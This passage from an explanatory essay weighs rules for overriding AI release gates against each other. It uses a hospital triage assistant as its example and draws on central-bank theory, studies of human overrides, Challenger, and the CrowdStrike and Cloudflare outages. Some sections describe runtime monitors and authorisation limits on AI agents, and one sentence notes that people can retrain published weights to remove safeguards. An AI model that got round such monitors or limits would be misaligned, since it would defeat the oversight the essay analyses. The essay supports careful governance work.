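The calculation also treats every wrong block as equally harmful. During a flu outbreak, a wrong block might do ten times the usual harm, so overrides could do more good than harm in that month but not in the rest of the year. The calculation leaves out deterrence as well. If overrides lead suppliers to test less, more unsafe versions will reach the gate next year, and that harm will not appear in this year's 26 decisions.

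### An override that costs something

Economists have looked for a position between a ban and free discretion, because central banks face the same choice. Kydland and Prescott use a simple model of unemployment:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expect, λ is a positive constant, and u* is the normal level of unemployment. A central bank can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But if people understand this and expect the inflation, xᵉ equals x on average, and the country has higher inflation while unemployment stays at u*. A strict rule would prevent this but would leave the bank unable to respond to a crisis.

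*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) proposes allowing overrides but attaching a penalty to them. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does. This keeps average inflation down, but the banker responds too little when something disrupts the economy. The government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does so. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal. When the disruption is extreme, the benefit would outweigh the penalty, so the banker responds more strongly to avoid being dismissed.

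For a release gate, this means the director should override only when obeying the gate would do more harm than overriding it, by more than some margin c. If c is infinite, overrides are banned, and if c is zero, the gate is only advisory. In her 2003 article, Lohmann criticises research on central banks for assuming one extreme or the other.

The analogy is limited because a central banker can change course to avoid dismissal, whereas software applies the same threshold whatever the director threatens. The option to override a software gate therefore affects decisions only when somebody uses it. The hospital can make overrides more burdensome, and also improve the decisions, with five requirements.

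Requiring a second independent approver can reduce the harm from overrides. Suppose two reviewers each release 80% of safe versions and 20% of unsafe ones, and a release needs both to approve. If their mistakes are independent, together they release 64% of safe versions and 4% of unsafe ones. With 50 safe versions among the 100, one reviewer causes a net harm of 10 units, while two produce a net benefit of 22. With only 10 safe versions, two still cause a net harm, but it falls from 82 units to about 12. Reviewers who read the same report under the same pressure will often make the same mistakes, so the second approver should come from outside the project and write down a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's.

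When the director overrides the gate, she should give her reasons in writing and include information the gate does not use, for example that the version in use misses 4% of urgent messages. If her only reason is that the result was close to the limit, she has no new information and is applying a looser threshold.

Lohmann (2003) argues that commitments hold because an audience will punish people who break them, but that audiences differ in how well they can recognise a good excuse. Voters notice when a country devalues its currency but can't follow the details of monetary policy, whereas specialists who watch the central bank can. Patients who read that their hospital released an AI system after a failed safety test may condemn a justified override as harshly as a reckless one. The hospital should still tell patients about the override, but it should also send the full record to outside clinicians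 who can judge the reasons.

Limiting a waiver to two clinics reduces the benefit of a good release and the harm of a bad one in the same proportion, so the limit alone can't justify a release whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The waiver is useful because the hospital can learn from it. If nurses check every label during the thirty days, they can stop an unsafe version early, while a safe one can go on to pass the gate. The waiver should end automatically, because otherwise nobody may get round to ending it.

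Someone should later review every override to check whether it was right. If most overrides of one criterion were right, the committee should change that criterion. The reviewer should also examine some refused requests, because approved requests can't show whether the approvers are too strict.

Overriding the gate must have consequences for the people who decide to do it. A fine paid from a hospital's budget might not trouble a director who is about to move to another job. The consequences must not be so severe that nobody uses the override in a real emergency. Changing the rule must also be at least as hard as overriding it, or people will change the rule instead.

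Even an override that is burdensome to use can fail if suppliers come to expect it. They test less, more versions fail at the last minute, and the hospital more often finds the override worth the burden. Approvers could guard against this by refusing any request based on urgency that the supplier or the project team created.

### Releases and actions at run time

Two proposals for controlling AI systems seem to take opposite sides on overrides, but both mainly concern what a system does after its release.

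Kang and colleagues require that authorised people be able to override a system "at any time". This is compatible with the fixed limits and time-limited exceptions in the same design, because authorised people can always stop or change what an AI agent recommends but need an exception to the policy to go beyond a limit. In one example, payments may not exceed $500,000. When an agent requests a payment of $2.3 million to a country that isn't on the approved list, the software rejects it and escalates the case.

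The update procedure is the part of this proposal closest to a release gate. Kang and colleagues want every change to a system's knowledge to be validated, simulated and approved before use, and to be reversible. For example, experts would test a new diagnostic rule on five years of past cases before a reviewer approved it. Because approval comes after the tests and doesn't replace them, the reviewer has a veto over the update.

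Ahn's Forbidden-Boundary Principle sounds stricter, but it restricts the AI system more than the people in charge of it. When an AI agent's actions have outside consequences, they must stay within limits that people have authorised in advance. A separate monitor allows, holds or denies each action, and an unknown result must never count as permission for an irreversible, high-risk action. One sample rule forbids transfers to outside accounts "without explicit authorization", so a person can still authorise one. After a serious violation stops the system, it may restart only once someone has verified the repair and a person in a separate role has approved it.

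Ahn also warns that suddenly stopping a vehicle or a medical device can be dangerous. Stopping the hospital assistant is less dangerous, but nurses must be ready to take over the queue before anyone switches it off.

Ahn proposes evaluating releases in two stages. A system that fails a minimum condition, such as complying with legal prohibitions or giving people a way to get errors corrected, does not qualify for distribution, however high its other scores are. Missing data can't count as a pass. People then compare the remaining options on qualities such as performance and accessibility, and record any dissenting opinions. Ahn has not built or tested this process, so the proposal is not evidence that such a rule would work.

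### Four designs

| Design | May someone release a blocked version? | May someone stop a version that passed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | No | No | Nobody can act on a danger that the criteria missed |
| Ban on overrides to release only | No | Yes | A safe version stays blocked until there is new evidence or a new rule |
| Fixed hard conditions with a reviewable band | Only within the band | Yes | People will argue about which conditions are fixed |
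| Advisory gate | Yes | Yes | Suppliers have less reason to meet the thresholds |

A total ban on overrides is the hardest policy to defend. It would force the director to release an assistant that the hospital had tested almost entirely in English, although a third of its patients write in other languages. Allowing reviewers to block releases can also reduce total harm. Suppose that 5 of 100 versions that passed were unsafe, and a reviewer blocks 3 of them along with 9 of the 95 safe ones. If releasing an unsafe version does five times as much harm as blocking a safe one, she prevents 15 units of harm and causes 9. The same harm ratio is why overrides to release were such a poor choice. The hospital should still ask for written reasons and set an end date for each block, or a nurse who fears for her job could keep every version out of use.

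Banning only those overrides that release a blocked version makes sense when bad releases do much more harm than delays and the gate rarely blocks a safe version. It also makes sense when there is time to collect more evidence. Its weakness is an unforeseen emergency, such as discovering that the version in use misses 4% of urgent messages.

The third design combines fixed conditions with a range of cases that people may decide. Ahn's two stages have this form. AGO, the Italian consulting firm's gate, partly has it too, because a fixed set of failures always leads to a block. Zeloni and colleagues send every case that the gate doesn't promote, including blocked ones, to a consultant, and summarise this as "the gate escalates, humans decide". A hospital that wanted the block to be final would have to forbid the consultant from releasing the blocked version.

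Alsayed's framework is an advisory gate, because its readiness classes inform decisions without determining them. One class, "restricted", calls for limits on use and closer oversight. The people in charge of such a gate have no reason to weaken the thresholds, because they can ignore them. Whether suppliers take the thresholds seriously depends on how often the people in charge follow them. An advisory gate is reasonable when mistakes have minor consequences, or for a short time when a gate is new and nobody knows how often its results are wrong.

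The third design fits the hospital best. The 1% limit on missed urgent messages, the match between the tested and released versions, and the tested return to the previous version should be fixed. With written reasons, two approvers could release an assistant for up to thirty days if it sorts between 88% and 90% of all messages correctly or if its test results are between 30 and 45 days old. A version that fails a fixed condition would need a new test or a rule change that takes effect three months later. The hospital should also decide now what happens if the version in use proves dangerous. It could allow a replacement that fails the 1% limit if tests show that it misses far fewer urgent messages than both the current version and the nurses, and if no earlier version is safer.

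## What happened where people could override a rule

No published study appears to measure how often people override an AI release gate or how the resulting releases turn out. Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant comes closest, but it gives no data on overrides. Jarmak found no strong evidence that human approval gates work for AI coding agents and concluded that each team has to test its own gates.

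*Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016) sorts changes to ordinary software that failed automated tests into two groups. Developers fixed the "hard failures" before merging them into the program but merged the "soft failures" without a fix. Merging without a fix is close to overriding a gate in order to release. Any team with a pipeline could count its own soft failures and check which ones later caused problems.

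Better evidence comes from other fields, where people overrode rules or recommendations thousands of times and researchers could see at least some of the results.

### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms, and workers stayed about 25% longer once a location had adopted the test.

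The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided this count by the highest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Four green applicants went unhired while the yellow one was hired, which makes four exceptions. The highest number possible is 16, from hiring both reds, so the exception rate is 25%. The average exception rate in the study was 22%.

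In data covering 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired worse workers. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed about 6% less time than those hired by managers at the same location with similar applicants. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, since such exceptions should have led to better hires.

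Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. The six firms with data on output per hour showed no sign that managers were giving up long stays to get faster workers.

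The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it can't show that a complete ban would have been better. Occasional exceptions may have been good decisions.

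### Bail judges

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing what would have happened without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this for 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

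A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which says nothing about her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If a judge released 80% of defendants, ΔM is the difference between M for that group and M for the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. A positive ΔM means the judge's own choices made the decisions less accurate.

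Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so Angelova and colleagues could use the pattern across judges to estimate the missing rates.

On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The share who did better than the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%, since the standard error is 6.1 percentage points. But the differences between judges seem to be real, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

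The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group contained every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did worse. The group's overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Neither years of experience nor a law degree made a clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. How the judges used information that the algorithm did not have seems to have mattered most. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as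 race.

The weaker judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a hospital, this would be like rejecting a good version of the AI assistant because of recent alarming news about a different hospital's assistant.

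A reviewer who judged blocked AI releases no better than chance would approve the same share of safe and unsafe versions. If releasing an unsafe version did five times as much harm as blocking a safe one, her overrides would do more good than harm only when more than five in six blocked versions were safe, and a gate that was wrong that often would need replacing.

A recommendation can also influence people independently of the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who follows the recommendation can presumably point to it if something goes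 wrong. A medical director who approves a version that the gate has passed has the same protection, so her agreement is weak evidence that the gate was right.

### Call workers with faulty scores

People did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong data.

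De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the others. These extra investigations were often justified, since more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in this range.

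The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls marked as mandatory. About a third of the "mandatory" investigations therefore never took place, even though each exception needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee that overrides will be rare.

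The workers may have overridden wrong scores without noticing the errors, since they had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. The study examined past decisions, so the researchers could not vary these conditions to see which mattered. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong.

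This result can be reconciled with the other two. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were working as intended, and most people who tried to improve on their predictions failed. The hotline's tool was using wrong data, and the workers could see the correct data. People may be good at noticing when a rule's inputs don't match what they can see, even if they are poor at improving on a sound rule.

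This supports letting a reviewer override a release gate when they can show that its evidence is wrong, for example because the gate tested an earlier version of the AI system. Even then, the hospital can usually fix the test and rerun it within days, whereas a call worker can't delay a decision about a child in danger until the software is fixed.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and doctors override most of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined all 7,098 drug interaction warnings for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020 and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them.

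The reasons doctors gave suggest that these overrides were less reckless than they sound. In 33% of cases, the doctor promised to monitor the patient, and in another 27% to adjust the dose, as the software recommended. About 60% of the overrides were therefore closer to conditional waivers than to rejections of the warning. However, the figures record only what doctors selected on a screen, not whether they later did the monitoring.

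Many of the warnings may not have deserved attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher overall.

Frequent false alarms turn overriding into a habit. A doctor who reads her first few dozen alerts carefully finds that nearly all are irrelevant to her patients. Reading an alert takes time, while dismissing it takes one click and is nearly always right, so she eventually dismisses them without reading them. This is usually called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes it as a form of automatism that leads clinicians to miss the alerts that could have prevented harm.

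The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors read the alerts they override. Suppose 7 of 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 92. If she reads them all, she may override 92 of the 93 false alarms and act on every real one. If she overrides alerts without reading them, she will miss about six of the seven real ones. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of alerts against the patients' records.

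Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In another study they cite, however, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

Engineers at a hospital's AI supplier might develop alert fatigue the way prescribing doctors do, because their pipeline can run the gate after every change to the program. The hospital will not, because it releases a new version of its assistant only every few months. If most failures in the pipeline come from unreliable tests, engineers will learn to click past them and will probably click past real failures too. The remedy is to repair the tests, or to let the unreliable ones report a problem without blocking. Requiring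 a longer explanation for each override would not help, because engineers would copy and paste it.

### The Challenger waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the accident found that NASA had been waiving one of its own launch rules for months.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, with a backup ring behind each main one. After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on a backup ring in a nozzle joint, which meant the main seal had failed. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on further flights until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

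Each waiver covered a single flight, and the justification was written down. According to a document discussed at the Presidential Commission's hearings, a leak check confirmed that the backup ring was in place, and O-rings had survived erosion in tests. On the document's last page, someone had handwritten "constraint can be lifted by project manager".

The officials who gave final approval for Challenger's flight did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. One of them was Jesse Moore, who headed the flight readiness review. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the matter did not appear in the several inches of paper the reviews produced.

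The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of process the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, without knowingly breaking the rules. When the next shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more normal, and the earlier decision became a reason to accept it again.

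But six safe flights are very weak evidence of safety. They are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 39% on each flight, by the same calculation that requires 299 urgent messages without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. Even the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch are compatible with a chance as high as about 12%.

The waived constraint concerned a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments of the booster. The waived problem was therefore not the exact cause of the accident, though obeying the constraint would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Challenger is also a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. It can't show how often waiving a constraint does harm, because commissions don't investigate waivers that end well.

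Time limits and written reasons for waivers are not enough. If the medical director renews a thirty-day waiver six times for the same reason, the hospital has in effect changed its rule, but no single record shows this. The hospital should number the waivers for each criterion and send the second one, along with the first, to someone more senior. The person who imposed a condition should also not be able to waive it alone.

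### What carries over to release gates

Hiring managers, judges, call workers and doctors make many similar decisions about individuals. In the hiring study, each manager made about 200 hires on average, and each judge in the bail study decided about 600 cases. A medical director might consider one or two overrides a year, so she gets far less practice. Her mistakes also reach far more people, because each decision affects every patient who writes to the hospital.

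More practice doesn't necessarily bring more learning, though. The managers in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired, and when a released defendant was arrested again, a different judge usually heard the new case. Researchers could later link decisions to results, but the people who made the decisions often couldn't. This may be one reason so many of them kept overriding badly. A hospital can avoid this lack of feedback by telling its reviewers what happened after each decision.

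The bail results may understate what careful reviewers can do. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. A hospital deciding whether to release an AI system can take several days, ask a statistician and a nurse for their views, and run another test.

In the cases where discretion helped, people had relevant information that the rule lacked, and they knew how to use it. The call workers had the call and the correct records, and the stronger judges knew which facts about a defendant mattered. Extra information alone was not enough, because the weaker judges had it too and did worse with it. A director who overrides a block should also explain why her extra information predicts fewer missed messages.

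The number of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, but the stronger and weaker judges overrode about equally often. A hospital has to judge its overrides by how they turned out. It would need 17 in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that more than five in six were right, and at two overrides a year that would take more than eight years. It could learn sooner by pooling its records with other hospitals that use the same assistant, or by giving its reviewers old cases with the outcomes hidden and asking which versions they would have released.

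## Releasing under time pressure

The urgency of a flu outbreak can be a good reason for the medical director to release a blocked version of the assistant, but it doesn't make that version safer. If the version had a 2% chance of a serious flaw in October, it has the same chance in January. The only change is that waiting now does more harm.

The threshold already reflects some of the harm from delay. Maiorano set each threshold for the marketing assistant as a trade-off between speed and quality, and a hospital committee that chooses a 1% limit presumably knows that tests take weeks. To justify an exception, the director needs to point to harm from delay that the committee didn't expect.

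### What a week's delay costs

Suppose a new version of the assistant has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which would do 1,000 units of harm if everyone used the version. The hospital can release it to everyone now, test it for another week, which would find 60% of such flaws, or release it to 5% of users for a week, which would find 90%. A week's delay does 8 units of harm because messages wait longer.

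If p is the chance of a flaw and D the cost of a week's delay, the expected costs are:

- Release now: 1,000p
- Another week of tests: 400p + D
- A week at 5% of users: 50p + 100p + 0.95D

In the last line, 50p is the harm during the trial week, 100p is the later harm from flaws the trial didn't reveal, and 0.95D is the harm to the 95% of users who have to wait.

| Situation | Release now | Another week of tests | A week at 5% of users |
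|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week (p = 2%, D = 8) | 20 | 16 | 10.6 |
| The old version has failed (p = 2%, D = 20) | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| The old version has failed (p = 4%, D = 20) | 40 | 36 | 25 |

In an ordinary week, the trial is clearly the best choice. If the old version has failed and nurses are sorting everything by hand, delay means a loss of 20 units. Immediate release then becomes slightly better than the trial, even though the new version is as risky as before. If the chance of a flaw is 4%, the trial is again the best choice by a wide margin.

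With delay at 20 units, the best choice changes when the chance of a flaw is about 2.2%. The director can't measure this chance during an emergency, and could hardly measure it even in a quiet year. If the hospital had released 50 versions and only one had a serious flaw, the true chance could still be as high as 9%.

She can still compare the two possible mistakes. If the chance is really 2%, running the trial is 2 units worse than releasing at once. If it is 4%, releasing at once is 15 units worse than running the trial. The trial is the better choice unless she is at least 88% sure that the chance is 2%. The hospital can also ask its testers to write down an estimate when they finish testing each version, before anyone has asked for an exception. An estimate made during the outbreak, by people who want the version released, will probably be too low.

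Estimates of the harm from delaying a release can be biased in the same way. A frontier developer may also include the harm from letting a competitor get ahead, which is even harder to check.

The example also conveniently assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users exposed, that the hospital can withdraw the version as soon as it finds a flaw, and that repairing the flaw causes no further loss.

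### Staged release and other compromises

The trial in the example is a staged release. The hospital gives the version to a small group, watches what happens, and then extends it to larger groups or withdraws it. This limits the harm from a flaw and provides evidence from real use.

How much a trial reveals depends on the flaw. At 40 urgent messages a day, the 5% of users in the trial would send about 14 in a week. A version that misses 3% of urgent messages would have about a 65% chance of catching all 14. It would have to miss about 15% of urgent messages to have a 90% chance of missing at least one during the trial. The trial would soon reveal an assistant that crashes, but it could easily fail to reveal one that misses three times as many urgent messages as the hospital allows. If the trial revealed only 40% of flaws, the loss in an ordinary week would be 20.6 units, which is worse than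 releasing at once. Nurses also have to check the labels during the trial, because otherwise a missed urgent message looks like a routine one.

A staged release offers no protection if a flaw does its full harm at once. Suppose the flaw exposes every patient's records on the first day, however few people use the version. The expected harm from the trial is then 27.6 units, 20 from the possible leak and 7.6 from the delay, compared with 16 from another week of tests.

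The hospital could instead give everyone a restricted version of the assistant. For example, it could let the assistant move messages up the queue but never down. If the assistant missed an urgent message, the patient would then wait about as long as before, plus the time nurses spent on messages moved ahead of it. This works less well if nurses start to assume that messages the assistant hasn't moved up are routine. Restricting functions doesn't work at all when the dangerous function is the one people need.

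For real emergencies, the hospital can agree in advance on an emergency path, a faster procedure with a smaller fixed set of hard conditions. It might drop the 90% criterion for all messages and the 30-day limit on test results, and keep three conditions:

- The test results come from this exact version.
- The hospital has tested a return to an earlier version.
- On stored urgent messages that the supplier has never seen, the new version misses far fewer than the version in use.

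Nurses could check all three conditions in a day or two, but a break-glass bypass in the release software can drop every condition at once. The committee also has to define an emergency, as laws with urgency exceptions try to do, and count how often people use the emergency path. The path fails if suppliers and managers start planning to use it, because its smaller set of conditions becomes the hospital's ordinary gate.

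An expiry date on a waiver limits how long the exception lasts, if the deployment system restores the earlier version on that date. The limit can still fail if, for example, a hospital has let its temporary staff go in the meantime, because switching off its AI assistant may then do more harm than renewing the waiver.

Staff should be able to return to an earlier version without passing the gate, but this doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw or can't read records that the new one has changed. A faulty version can also cut off access to the machines that need the repair.

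Most of these measures stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy the model and remove its restrictions. The developer can't withdraw those copies, even when a waiver expires. Offering the model through the developer's own servers first would reveal many ordinary faults, but it couldn't show what people might do with the model after retraining it to ignore its safeguards. Publishing weights therefore requires stronger evidence than opening a service that the developer can close again, and urgency is a weaker reason to do it.

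### Google's error budgets

A team that releases too fast can also damage its service through a series of small failures, none of which would justify blocking a version by itself. Google limits these failures with an error budget, which it describes in its books on Site Reliability Engineering, its approach to keeping large online services running. Each service has a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them.

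The reliability objective is below 100% because nearly every improvement carries some risk. Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls change the number one source of outages, and argues that a team aiming for perfect reliability could only react to failures. As long as some of the error budget, the amount of failure the objective allows, remains, developers may use it to release new features quickly.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model policy for an invented game service. If the service exceeds its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its objective. Because the four-week window moves forward each day, one day with 1,200 errors would keep the freeze in place for about four weeks.

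During the freeze, developers must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. They may keep working on features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure. As written, this exception lets them develop features but not release them. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, or 200 errors in this example, requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair.

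If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood doesn't explicitly give this officer the power to lift a freeze, but the officer could end the freeze by ruling that 300 of the 1,200 errors shouldn't count. The power to settle disputes can therefore work like a power to override.

Google Cloud (2018) describes the freeze as a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to spend more of their time on reliability. Even if engineers never find the cause of an outage, Google Cloud says they can justify resuming releases once the outage has dropped out of the window, provided they are confident that a recurrence would be easier to trace and less harmful.

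Staged release makes the error budget last longer. A version of the game service that failed on every request for an hour would cause about 1,500 errors if released to all users, which is more than the whole budget, but about 15 if released to 1% of them. This is why O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends phased rollouts and 1% experiments as a way to launch faster.

The hospital could adopt a similar freeze. It receives about 1,120 urgent messages in four weeks, so a 1% budget would allow 11 misses, and the twelfth would stop all new versions except repairs. However, Google's servers can count failed requests automatically, whereas someone at the hospital has to find each missed message. A player whose request fails can also try again. The hospital should not treat 11 missed patients as an allowance for faster releases, so it should use the count only as an alarm. The freeze would also stop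 good versions, because it depends on past failures rather than evidence about the next version.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

An update that is exempt from a freeze can still be released in stages. At the security company CrowdStrike, though, updates meant for fast response skipped the stages that its other software went through.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs a sensor inside the kernel, the central part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing.

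CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. In February 2024, the company had added a template for detecting a new kind of attack. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. An update that used the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows. The mistake got past every check:

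1. When engineers built the sensor, no tool compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied.
2. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing one.
3. A stress test in March also passed, because it too failed to trigger the fault.
4. Four updates based on the template went out in March and April and worked, again with wildcards in the 21st field.
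5. On 19 July, the Content Validator, the program that checked each update before release, examined one that did use the field. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and passed the update.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists four earlier releases without a failure among the company's reasons for releasing the July update, along with the March stress test and its trust in the validator. Four such releases are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, and these four provided no evidence about the 21st field.

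Nobody overrode a gate to release the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the update had tested as clean and that staff had followed the process. A ban on overrides would therefore have made no difference. A staged release probably would have helped, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a certain kind of routine notification, so a trial on a small group of computers should have revealed the fault quickly.

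CrowdStrike already released the sensor's own code in stages, first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was instead "Rapid Response Content", which tells the sensor what to look for. CrowdStrike designed this content to be released quickly because attackers constantly change their methods. It also classed the content as configuration data rather than code, although the content could crash a computer just as code could.

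CrowdStrike used the fast route routinely, sending out 10 to 12 such updates a day, each to all customers at once. It said the July update went out "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm, but the company treated all updates of this kind as urgent rather than judging the urgency of each one.

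CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to restart many of the crashed ones by hand and delete the faulty file. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online a week later. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from another security firm, Symantec, had crashed Windows in 2007. Symantec responded by building a way to restore a working state automatically and by releasing its updates in stages.

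CrowdStrike fixed the fault and changed its release process. Its build tools now check that the numbers of fields match, and the sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it. Tests must use something other than a wildcard in every field. The company also tests each update individually and sends it first to a small trial group, then to progressively larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect data.

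Customers can now decide when and where to install these updates, and Meyers testified that CrowdStrike can't overrule their choice. A hospital can install each update on its office computers first and on its operating theatre computers later, though the theatre computers will lack the latest protection in the meantime. Leaving this choice to customers is sensible because the harm from delay differs between them, and they know more about it than the supplier does.

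### When the emergency measure is the faulty release

Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually. Then they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, and switched the tool off through a separate system that sent settings to every server within seconds.

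Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers turned off a rule with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The company had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and using it here exposed an error that had been in the code for years. About 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served failed for some 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure. They had treated the protective change as a release that needed care, but switching something off as harmless.

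An emergency measure can also be riskier than the problem it is meant to solve. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which failed to end the outage and created a new problem. Google concluded that the risk of a remedy should be proportional to the severity of the outage. Switching off the hospital's assistant is also a change, and staff should test it on a quiet day.

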